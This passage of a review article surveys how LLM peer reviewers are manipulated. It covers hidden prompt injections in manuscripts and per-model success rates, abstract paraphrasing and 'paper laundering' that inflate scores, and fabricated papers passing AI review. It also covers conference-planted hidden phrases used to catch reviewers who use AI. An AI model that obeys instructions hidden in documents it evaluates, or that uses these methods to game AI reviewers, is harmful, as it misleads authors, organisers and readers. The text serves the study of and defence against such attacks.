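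Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues tested a much larger set of papers in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, a workshop paper from December 2025, and found small effects. The set contained 400 papers, half accepted and half rejected, from ICLR and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading machine-learning conference. On a ten-point scale, hidden text raised GPT-4o mini's average score by about 0.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 0.4 to 0.45. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average rose by 0.01 for ICLR papers and fell by 0.10 for NeurIPS papers, and neither change was statistically significant.

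Bonifazi and colleagues also report that hidden text can backfire when the model recognises it. With hidden text inserted, GPT-4o mini gave one ICLR paper a score of 1 and another a score of 3, both far below its usual range. It cited the hidden instruction as a reason in the review that gave the 1. That is one documented case among hundreds of papers, which is too little evidence to say that an author should expect hidden text to backfire.

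In the same paper, Bonifazi and colleagues tested a reviewer who wants a negative review. They told the models to recommend rejection and give a low score, with and without the author's hidden praise in the file. GPT-4o mini's average score for ICLR papers fell from 5.54 to 4.03 when the reviewer asked for rejection, and the hidden praise recovered only about a third of the loss. For the two Gemini models, the praise made no significant difference. This agrees with Lin's informal finding that hidden text failed when the user had asked for criticism. But a fair reviewer can't use this as a defence, because asking for rejection replaces the author's bias with the reviewer's own. It also made Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores cluster tightly around 3, so they barely distinguished one paper from another.

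These models were poor judges of papers even without hidden instructions. Human scores separated accepted from rejected papers at both conferences in all four years, but the models' scores showed no significant difference between the two groups in 15 of 24 comparisons.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the top score in every manipulated run that Choi and colleagues made under the neutral prompt, but it hardly reacted to hidden instructions in the tests by Bonifazi and colleagues. The studies differed in almost everything but the model, including the field, the number of papers, the rating scale, the hidden wording and the reviewer's prompt. Bonifazi and colleagues told the models to act as rigorous conference reviewers, apply an acceptance rate like the conference's own and reject unsound papers directly. That prompt may have anchored the scores, although strictness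 alone did not protect Gemini in the urology test.

Another possibility is that the hidden text never reached the model. Keuper's test of the Gemini chat service shows that this can happen with PDFs. Tomazini and colleagues uploaded Word files to Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, and the white text in them evidently reached the model. But in the study by Bonifazi and colleagues, the same PDFs raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores, so the text must have reached at least that model.

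Results for GPT-5 mini also differ between studies. In Keuper's test, one sentence of praise made it favour every paper. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, gave the same model 1,441 papers and found that general instructions to be positive raised ratings only modestly, though more specific ones had a substantial effect. Their review request was much more demanding than Keuper's. They told the model to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and gave it an example paper for each possible rating, chosen because all its human reviewers had agreed on that rating. These examples may have made the model harder to sway with general praise, but no one has yet tested their effect separately from the other differences.

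The same behaviour can look alarming or harmless depending on the outcome measure. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of tested papers whose AI review changed in the manipulator's favour, but each team defines success differently. One may count a small rise in the score, while another may require the recommendation to change from reject to accept. A small change in the average score can also hide a larger effect on the number of top-rated papers. In the study by Bonifazi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's average score rose by only 0.3 points, but the number of ICLR papers that it rated 7, its highest score for any unaltered paper, doubled.

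How much a hidden instruction can raise acceptance depends on the acceptance rate without it. In the urology test, the models accepted none of the unaltered manuscripts under the neutral prompt, so acceptance could rise by almost 100 percentage points. In Keuper's test, Mistral Medium's acceptance rate was already 99%, so it could rise by only one point. Comparing the two increases is therefore a poor way to judge which model is easier to manipulate.

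### Have newer models become harder to move?

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. The newest comparison in this group, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), includes four models released between March and May 2026 and shows clear improvement from some developers and none from others. It tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. The researchers hid a short instruction, much like those in the arXiv preprints, using a doctored font that showed human readers a harmless line of text.

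The team took the unaltered papers that each model had rated below 8 out of 10 and calculated the share that scored higher with the hidden instruction. The table gives this share for ten of the models.

| Model | Version from | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 55.0% | 59.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
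| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 22.1% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |

OpenAI's small models became much more resistant to hidden instructions between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini and have changed little since. Claude Haiku 4.5 also largely resisted, whereas its predecessor Claude 3 Haiku complied completely in the urology test, though that test used a different hidden text in a different field. Google's small models show no improvement over nearly a year. GPT-5.4 is also evidence against Keuper's suggestion that better instruction-following makes a model easier to manipulate, because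 it is among the most capable models compared and among the hardest to manipulate.

The percentages may overstate how much hidden instructions affect the resistant models. Li, Xiong and colleagues compared one review of the unaltered paper with one of the altered paper, and repeated runs of a commercial model can differ slightly even at its most predictable setting. Some of the 7% to 13% of papers whose scores rose under GPT-5.4 would probably have scored higher in a second review even without the alteration. GPT-5.4's reviews also contained fewer negative points for about a third of the papers, but ordinary variation would explain this if they contained more negative points for another third.

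The percentages for the Gemini models need a different correction because they cover only papers that the model had not already rated 8 or higher. Gemini 3 Flash gave at least an 8 to about 87% of the unaltered ICLR 2025 papers. The hidden instruction raised 62.6% of the remaining papers to 8 or above, which is about 8% of all the ICLR 2025 papers. At NeurIPS 2022, where the model had scored the unaltered papers lower, the instruction raised about 29% of all papers to that level. For GPT-5.4, the share of all papers raised to 8 or above stayed below 5% at every conference.

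Leniency varies just as much between developers. GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, rated NeurIPS papers 2.4 points higher. A harsh model's scores have more room to rise, so the small changes in GPT-5.4's scores are better evidence of resistance to hidden instructions than equally small changes in a lenient model's scores would be.

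GPT-4o mini's results suggest that these percentages are not fixed properties of a model. The same instruction raised its score for 96% of the lower-rated papers from NeurIPS 2022 but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. A difference in rating scale can't explain the gap, because the rate was 92% at ICLR 2023, which used the same scale as ICLR 2025.

A model's size also seems to affect how far hidden instructions move its reviews. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) found that the instructions hardly moved GPT-5, moved GPT-5 mini more, and moved several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, much further. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested mostly small or cheap versions, so their results may not apply to Google's larger models. But small models are relevant to private use. Tomazini and colleagues chose free or inexpensive models because individual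 reviewers are most likely to use them, and a reviewer using a chatbot to save time may not think to check which version it is.

Li, Xiong and colleagues compared all 12 models using one blunt instruction. They tried other wordings only on Gemini 3 Flash, where wording changed the results more than anything else they varied. Zhu and colleagues moved GPT-5 mini further with specific instructions than with general ones, and Collu and colleagues had more success with text adapted to a particular system. GPT-5.4's result is therefore reassuring about crude attempts such as those in the 2025 preprints, but a determined author might have more success. Such an author might not need hidden text, because rewording the paper alone can also raise an AI reviewer's score.

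Chatbots in everyday use still followed some hidden text in 2026. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes how ICML hid markers in manuscripts that year and then penalised reviewers who had broken a promise not to use a model. Those markers asked for something harmless, and a model may follow such a request more readily than one for a favourable verdict.

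None of the experiments passed a manipulated AI review on to an editor or area chair, who might have overruled it. Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence that manipulation of any kind has changed a real conference or journal decision.

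## Raising an AI reviewer's score without hidden text

An author can raise an AI reviewer's score with ordinary, visible prose. In June 2026, Li and colleagues at the University of Oxford and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reported that rewording the abstract alone sometimes raised the score, although the abstract made up only about 3.5% of the text in the conference papers they tested.

### When rewording leaves merit unchanged

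Li and colleagues limit how much rewording manuscript x into x′ may change V, expert judgement of the paper's merit. They require |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε, where ε allows for the ordinary noise in human reviewers' judgements. The new text must also read like normal scientific writing so that it does not stand out.

They justify the limit on V by appealing to the author's interests. People will keep reading papers alongside AI reviewers, so an author gains little from a version that pleases the model but annoys experts. But a version that experts also preferred would suit the author just as well, and the AI reviewer would then be right to raise its score.

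The tolerance also has to be wide, because human reviewers disagree so much. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS suggesting that different reviewers would have reached a different decision on roughly half of the accepted papers. A rewording could make a paper noticeably better or worse to read and still have an effect within that range of disagreement.

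### The abstract experiment

Li and colleagues used 80 papers that conferences had rejected in 2025, because rejected authors have the most to gain. Forty were human-written papers from ICLR, and 40 were AI-written papers from Agents4Science, a conference for AI-generated research. The team added 20 medical papers that the journal *Nature Communications* had accepted. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

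A language model wrote three kinds of new abstract. Meaning-preserving versions restated the original in other words, rewritten versions started over from a summary of the paper, and overclaiming versions made the contribution sound more important. In each round, the model wrote several abstracts, the AI reviewer scored the paper with each one, and the highest-scoring abstract became the starting point for the next round.

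The AI reviewer then rated the original paper and the final version eight times each. A rewording counted as successful if the average rating rose and the two sets of ratings differed significantly at the 5% level.

| Papers | Rewording | Successes | Average gain among successes (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 conference papers | Best of three kinds | About 38% | 1.31 (Gemini), 0.88 (GPT) |
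| Those the AI first rated "reject" | Best of three kinds | Over 50% | At least 1.25 |
| Those the AI first rated borderline | Best of three kinds | Under 30% | About 0.75 |
| 20 journal papers, Gemini | Rewritten only | 20% | 0.66 |
| 20 journal papers, GPT | Rewritten only | 5% | 1.0 |

Rewritten abstracts worked best of the three kinds, especially on GPT-5.4 Mini. Abstracts tuned on one model also raised scores from others, including the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They raised scores less often on the other models, but by about as much when they did. An author therefore doesn't need to know which model will review the paper.

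The gains in the table cover only the successes. If the other papers' scores had not changed, the average gain over all 80 papers would be about half a point for Gemini and a third of a point for GPT. The team also removed appendices before the review, so the abstract made up a larger share of the model's input than it would with a full submission.

A higher score does not always change the recommendation. On the ICLR scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. The papers first rated "reject" had averages below 4, so a gain of 1.25 would still leave a typical one short of acceptance, although some individual reviews jumped from 3 to 6. A borderline paper that gains 0.75 is more likely to cross the threshold. The larger gains among the lowest-rated papers would matter more if the organiser used the model only to discard the weakest papers.

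Some of the difference between those two groups may be regression to the mean. A paper can be in the "reject" group partly because its first ratings happened to be low, and a second set would then tend to be higher even with the same abstract. Reviewing the unaltered papers a second time would have measured this effect, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could sway area chairs, but neither the main text nor the appendix describes a test of this on people or on a model. The summary on their group's website repeats the warning without data. The nearest evidence is that the eight ratings varied less when abstracts were rewritten with their meaning preserved. An area chair who ran the model several times as a check would see consistently favourable ratings and might trust them more, though the experiment didn't measure how far people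 anchor on an AI score.

### How much of this could be chance?

The 38% counts a paper as a success if any of the three kinds of abstract passed the test. A rewording with no effect would pass a single test about one time in twenty. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The true chance is probably lower, because all three comparisons use the same eight reviews of the original paper, so their errors are correlated.

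Even the full 14% would not explain the result. If 14% of the papers unaffected by rewording passed anyway, about 28% of all the papers would still have to be real successes to bring the total to 38%.

In the same paper, at least one kind of new abstract raised the average rating for more than 60% of the papers tested, counting rises that weren't significant. This is much weaker evidence and doesn't show that rewording works. If rewording did nothing, the original and the three new versions would be equally likely to get the highest average, so at least one new version would beat the original up to 75% of the time, with ties lowering that figure.

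On the journal papers, GPT-5.4 Mini's 5% is one paper out of 20, the number of false successes expected from 20 tests at the 5% level. Gemini's 20% is four papers, which chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time, so the effect on Gemini is probably real, though small. Li and colleagues suggest that rewording did less here because journal papers are longer, so the abstract was only about 1.5% of the text. Another possible reason is that reviewers and editors had already improved these abstracts before publication.

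### Did the papers' merit really stay the same?

Li and colleagues did not measure V. They assumed it stayed constant because they changed only the abstract, not the methods or results. No human reviewer scored both versions. The language model that wrote the meaning-preserving abstracts also checked that their meaning had not changed.

The assumption is weakest for the rewritten abstracts, which worked best. According to the appendix, the team asked for versions that were clearer, better motivated and more specific about methods, while staying within what the paper supported. An experienced colleague might give the same advice. Even the overclaiming versions were meant to be milder than the name suggests, since the model was told not to invent results and to keep claims in proportion to the evidence. If the model followed these instructions, some of the new abstracts may have been better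 than the originals, and people might have scored those papers higher too.

In an earlier experiment, *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) ran a similar search on the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, each submitted to one of five conferences and not accepted. Three doctoral students compared 64 of the new abstracts with the originals and rated how well the meaning matched, from 0 to 2. Their average ratings were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. But for the ICLR manuscripts, the AI reviewers' average score was 4.2 out of 10 with the original abstract, 4.6 with an ordinary paraphrase, and between 5.2 and 6.4 after the search, depending on which model did the rewording.

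Kaneko chose manuscripts that the AI reviewers had scored below half the maximum, so regression to the mean probably contributed to these gains. Regression would also have raised the scores of the ordinary paraphrases, which gained only 0.4 points, so most of the rise must have come from the search. The students' ratings are good evidence that two abstracts with nearly the same meaning can get very different scores. But the students judged only meaning, and a reviewer may fairly prefer whichever of two equivalent abstracts makes the argument easier to follow.

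In the Oxford experiment, successful rewording raised the marks for soundness and contribution more than the mark for presentation, which seems to offer another way to settle the question. A better abstract might deserve a higher mark for presentation, but it cannot make an experiment more rigorous. Li and colleagues conclude that the rewording had inflated the AI reviewer's assessment of the science.

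This argument does not account for what the marks cover. The rubric defines soundness partly as whether the evidence supports the paper's central claims, and authors state those claims in the abstract. If a new abstract fits the evidence better, a higher mark for soundness may be fair. Presentation covers the whole manuscript, and more than 96% of the text had not changed, so there was little reason to raise that mark. A good first impression may instead raise every mark the model gives. That would be a fault, since the experiments were the same in both versions. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

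The team also tested whether the new abstracts were simply more fluent by measuring how easily an older language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the text. The rewritten abstracts were slightly harder to predict than the originals, and the other two kinds were about the same. Smoother prose is therefore an unlikely cause. But a specific, informative sentence can be harder to predict than a vague one, so this test does not rule out that the new abstracts communicated better.

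So far, the abstract experiments have shown that an AI reviewer's score can move by a point or more while the evidence stays the same, but not how much of that movement is undeserved. A blind comparison would measure this directly, by having human reviewers score either the original or the reworded paper without knowing which they had. Because human scores vary so much, the test would need many papers and several reviewers for each.

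### Revising the whole paper to satisfy the AI reviewer

An author can also ask a chatbot to review a draft and then revise the paper to address its criticisms. Baumann and colleagues automated this with 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. They gave a language model the full text and an AI review, and had it rewrite the paper once, with no new experiments and nobody checking the result. This process, which they call paper laundering, cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and AI reviewers, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

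Regression to the mean cannot explain the gain, because these papers were a random sample. One of the four sets of instructions told the rewriting model to try to subvert the AI reviewer, so a quarter of the combinations mix rewriting with something closer to prompt injection. But scores rose significantly in nearly all the combinations, so the other three sets must have worked too.

Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewritten papers used cautious words such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust" more often. The cautious wording may have raised scores partly because the AI reviewers were instructed to reward authors for being open about limitations. Other edits changed the content, and Baumann and colleagues judge that most of these added interpretations the experiments did not support. Such additions make a paper worse, so if its score rises, that is better evidence of a faulty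 reviewer than a higher score for a reworded abstract.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, object that unrestricted rewriting does not separate a paper's content from its presentation. They kept all data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results fixed and had an automated system revise the framing over several rounds, using the AI reviewer's comments to choose each change. Across more than 500 recent preprints, the average score rose by 1.21 points, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point.

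Revisions that changed how a reader would interpret the work raised scores much more than polishing the prose or formatting did. Highlighting strengths worked reliably, but attempts to answer criticisms often backfired. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers can confuse discussing a limitation with resolving it. An author could therefore get credit for writing about a missing experiment instead of running it. This confusion is clearer evidence of a fault than higher scores alone, because better writing can't supply the missing result.

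| Study | Text changed | Papers | AI reviewers | Gain on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | Abstract | 128 from the ICLR group | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 to 2.2, by rewording model |
| Li and colleagues | Abstract | 80 | GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 and 1.31, successes only |
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper, one rewrite | 60 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 |
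| Yang and colleagues | Framing throughout, evidence fixed | Over 500 | GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | 1.21 |

These gains are not directly comparable because the teams chose their papers differently, but repeated feedback from an AI reviewer seems to matter more than how much text changes. Kaneko's search raised scores more than a single rewrite of the whole paper, though it changed only abstracts. When Yang and colleagues compared methods on some of their papers, repeated revisions also raised scores more than a single rewrite.

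Knowing which model will review the paper also helps. In Kaneko's experiment, abstracts scored higher when the same model reworded and reviewed them, and they kept part of that advantage when another model reviewed them. Baumann and colleagues saw larger gains from GPT reviewers than from Claude and suggest that models favour their own writing. But both of their rewriting models were versions of GPT, so the GPT reviewers may have been easier to sway whichever model did the rewriting. An organiser who keeps the reviewing model secret would reduce the risk but not remove it.

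### Where editing becomes manipulation

Conferences generally allow authors to make these changes. ICML's 2026 rules let authors use language models for writing. The conference also gave authors feedback from a Google AI tool before the deadline, as Li and colleagues note in their appendix. An author who revised a paper to address that feedback was doing by hand much of what paper laundering automates.

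Intention could separate manipulation from ordinary editing. Someone who searches for wording that raises the score is closer to manipulation than someone who edits to make the text clearer for readers, but both can end up with the same abstract, so an organiser cannot tell them apart from the paper. Accuracy is a more practical test. An abstract that claims more than the results support is at fault regardless of who wrote it or why, and a reviewer can check it against the rest of the paper. This test would catch exaggeration and invented interpretations, but not an accurate abstract tuned to a model's preferences.

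Baumann and colleagues respond to the objection that laundering simply improves papers. They agree that AI can make a manuscript more readable, but point out that laundering adds no evidence, targets the AI reviewer's preferences and leaves nobody checking the text. Authors are responsible for everything they submit, so they risk committing plagiarism or misconduct without knowing it. These are good reasons not to submit an unread rewrite, but they do not show that a rewrite the author has checked is any worse for readers.

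Their comparison with human reviewers is more persuasive. People also respond to style, but their biases differ and partly cancel out when several of them read a paper. AI reviewers have more preferences in common, and the same rewording often works on several models, so authors would have a reason to write in the same style. After laundering, the abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to one another by a numerical measure of meaning. This growing similarity would be a problem for organisers even if every author had acted honestly.

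Authors who can spend more may have a further advantage. The abstract search took about five minutes and cost about one dollar for a ten-page paper. Li and colleagues also tried a search with about 17 times the budget on a paper where the cheaper search had found no significant improvement. The paper's rating rose by about one point, on top of an earlier gain of half a point. This is only one paper, and most research groups can afford 17 dollars. The gap between authors who run such searches and those who don't may be wider than the gap between those with larger and smaller budgets.

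Rewriting an abstract without changing its meaning raised the AI reviewer's score more often for human-written papers than for AI-written ones. Li and colleagues suggest that AI-written papers may already be close to the style an AI reviewer prefers. The comparison relies on small groups, one with only about 12 cases. If the result holds up, people who write their own papers would have the most to gain from using AI for their writing, and may come under the most pressure to do so.

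### Papers with no research behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers with invented results, not just reworded papers about real research. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments, and three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. The papers contained no hidden instructions, and GPT-5 got no feedback from the reviewers.

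To define acceptance, the team had the same reviewers score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They set one threshold at an average score of 7 to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. The second threshold, 6.67, was the lowest score at which a real submission had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by people.

The team tried six sets of writing instructions. Depending on the set, 32% to 67% of the invented papers passed the higher threshold, and 49% to 82% passed the lower one. The 82% reported in the abstract is the best result at the lower threshold, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) points out that it comes from AI review and is not a conference acceptance rate. The results at the higher threshold are more informative, because about 32% of real submissions should pass it. Invented papers did at least that well under every set of instructions.

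The reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and recommended acceptance anyway, as in the urology test with planted flaws. Depending on the instructions, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the invented papers, but still gave 26% to 52% of those papers a score high enough for acceptance. The other two models raised such concerns about fewer than one paper in ten.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review, using 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed the higher threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Only o3 identified invented papers clearly better than chance, with 67% accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 45% of the real ones. When its only task was to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the invented papers and 84% of the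 real ones, so a flag was very weak evidence that a paper was invented.

No people reviewed the invented papers, so the experiment cannot show whether human reviewers would have done better. Human review does let some fabricated material through. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detection, found more than 100 invented citations in 51 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). A false citation does not mean that a paper's results are false, but a reviewer can look up a citation in a minute, while checking an experiment may require repeating it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 such citations, argues that researchers still know little about why reviewers miss them.

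The AI reviewers in this test date from 2025 and could not search the literature or run code, so newer systems with those tools might do better. They would still have trouble if they saw only the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* describes audits of papers from two AI research systems for hidden faults in the methods. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The audits were 53.7% accurate with the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate with records of how the system had done the work. Such faults can also occur without intent to deceive. In another test of an AI research system, five of twelve experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Organisers worried about unsound results would probably gain more by asking authors for code and experiment logs than by telling an AI reviewer to be more suspicious.

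## Hidden instructions planted by conferences to catch reviewers who use AI

Conferences have also planted hidden instructions in manuscripts to catch reviewers who break the rules on AI. The instructions direct a model to include telltale phrases in its review. ICML rejected almost 500 papers in 2026 after using this method. NeurIPS used it a few months later, and some of its reviewers objected publicly.

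### ICML's two policies

Venues have different rules on how reviewers may use AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, sorted the rules of computer science conferences and some general science journals into four groups. Some conferences banned language models entirely, including the computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV in 2026. *Nature* and the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) let reviewers use them only to improve the language of a review. In 2025, NeurIPS also let reviewers ask them about background concepts. ICLR and the Conference on Language Modeling did not prohibit any particular use in 2026 but required reviewers to disclose how they used the models. Rules can conflict even within a group. ACM conferences forbid reviewers to share a paper's content with a model, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is secure.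 A reviewer for several venues could easily break one venue's rules by following another's.

ICML banned AI in reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organisers ran surveys of past reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the second survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some AI use. These shares are rough because only 74 of the 500 people invited replied. The organisers decided to offer both options.

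Under ICML's conservative policy, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, except inadvertently in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing. They could also upload the manuscript to a service that would not train on it. But they could not ask a model for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or a draft of the review.

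Authors could insist on the conservative policy for their papers, and they did so for 7,041 main-track papers (29%). Anyone who insisted on it also had to be willing to review under it. About half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy. According to the organisers, every reviewer the trap caught under the conservative policy had chosen it or agreed to accept it.

### What the trap caught

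The organisers hid an instruction in each submission's PDF, telling a model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000. Software searched the finished reviews for the assigned phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

In March 2026, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the trap had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted those reviews. Fifty-one of the reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, and the organisers removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted the rest of their reviews.

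Each ICML submission must have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, known as a reciprocal reviewer. If the hidden instructions revealed that this person had broken the conservative policy, ICML desk-rejected the submission. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions.

Those papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues first reported 506, and copies of the original version of their post still show that number. They corrected it on 26 March, explaining that the other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Kim and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, also give 398.

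Main-track reviewers wrote an average of about five reviews each. Nine in ten of the reviewers caught by the trap had no more than half of their reviews flagged. In the organisers' tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so a reviewer who pasted in five unedited AI reviews would probably have had at least three flagged. Most of those caught therefore seem to have used AI for only some of their papers, or to have edited the text enough to remove a phrase the instruction asked for.

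### How random phrases protect honest reviewers

*Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that ICML adapted. A simpler trap would use a phrase that reviewers rarely write, but it could repeatedly and falsely flag someone who uses that phrase habitually. Old reviews are also a poor guide to what reviewers will write next, because their habits change, partly from reading so much AI text.

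Rao and colleagues instead have the organisers draw each paper's phrase at random from a list of N phrases. Each phrase is equally likely to be drawn, so if a human-written review happens to contain m phrases from the list, the chance that one of them is the assigned phrase is m/N. This holds for any writing style, because the randomness comes only from the draw.

A conference tests tens of thousands of reviews at once, so a small chance of error in each can add up to several false accusations. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of falsely flagging even one review in the whole batch. Let M be the sum of m over all the reviews. If people wrote every review, the expected number of false flags is M/N, and the chance of at least one is at most M/N. The organisers can keep this chance at or below a limit α by requiring M ≤ αN.

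If M is too large, they set aside the reviews that contain the most listed phrases, or the phrases that occur in the most reviews, until the condition holds. They must do this without looking at which phrase they assigned to which paper, or the guarantee would fail. The Bonferroni correction, a standard way of handling many tests, would divide α equally among the reviews, but at this scale each review's share would often be too small for the test to flag anything.

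Rao and colleagues tested three kinds of phrase on 10,022 ICLR reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, mixed with 100 AI reviews containing planted phrases. The last column of the table gives the share of those AI reviews that the test caught when the family-wise error rate was held to 1%.

| Planted phrase | Phrases on the list | Human reviews containing any of them | AI reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|
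| Invented citation | 109,989 | 2.6% | 100% |
| Opening words of the review | 1,200 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 99.8% | 0% |

The human reviews contained about 320 of the listed citations in total. Dividing by the 109,989 citations on the list gives 0.003 expected false flags, well within the limit. Only about 120 human reviews began with one of the listed openings, but that list is so short that dividing by its length gives 0.1, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the test had to ignore most of the reviews with a listed opening, including nearly all the AI-written ones. It falsely flagged no one in any of these cases.

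ICML asked for two phrases, which reduces the risk of false flags much further. Suppose a human review contains each of its assigned phrases with probability 1 in 10,000, independently. The probability that it contains both is 1 in 100 million, so 80,000 reviews would produce an expected 0.0008 false flags, compared with eight if ICML had asked for only one phrase. Independence is a reasonable assumption when organisers draw both phrases at random, but not if they choose two that tend to occur together.

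The organisers put the family-wise error rate at 0.0001 for the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, which is plausible. If each review had contained eight phrases from the list, it would have contained 28 of the roughly 14.5 billion possible pairs, and the expected number of false flags across all the reviews would have been about 0.0001. This calculation covers only coincidental matches, so honest reviewers who quoted the hidden text depended on the human check.

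### More ordinary phrases at NeurIPS

NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs". Some reviewers can consult a sanctioned model as part of an experiment the conference is running. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review, telling LLMs to include certain phrases in their reviews. According to The Transmitter, these included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper".

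An honest reviewer could easily write either phrase. If each phrase appeared independently in 1 in 100 human reviews, about eight of 80,000 reviews would contain both. The true number could be higher, because a reviewer who uses one stock phrase probably uses others.

Ordinary wording is safe if organisers draw it at random from a long enough list, but NeurIPS may not have done so. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same hidden instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If every paper had the same instruction, NeurIPS lost the protection that Rao and colleagues get from the random draw, and a reviewer who habitually uses the requested phrases could trigger the trap on every paper. However, a reviewer who skims an AI review before submitting it is less likely to notice ordinary phrases than an invented citation.

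The organisers may have had other safeguards, such as requiring several phrases or treating a match only as a reason to look closer. They told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the details without making the trap less effective. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results, so outsiders cannot tell how many reviewers it caught or how many, if any, it wrongly accused.

### Authors under suspicion

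Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight NeurIPS papers to review. He found hidden text in the first while handling the file in a way unrelated to AI. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection only after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it on Reddit.

Auer's mistake was reasonable, since authors had hidden instructions in papers the year before. He worries that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason and never learned that the conference had planted the text. The NeurIPS organisers say they replied to every reviewer who reported hidden text and asked them not to penalise the paper, but this does not help authors whose reviewers lowered the score without reporting it.

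A reviewer who knows that organisers plant hidden text may make the opposite mistake and ignore an instruction that an author wrote. Reviewers cannot reliably tell planted text from an author's, but organisers can by comparing the reviewer's copy with the file the author submitted. A general notice telling reviewers to report hidden text and not to judge the paper by it would prevent most of these errors.

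Such a notice would reveal that a trap exists, which the NeurIPS organisers wanted to avoid. ICML's trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people, which suggests that secrecy matters less than the NeurIPS organisers thought.

### How much AI use the trap missed

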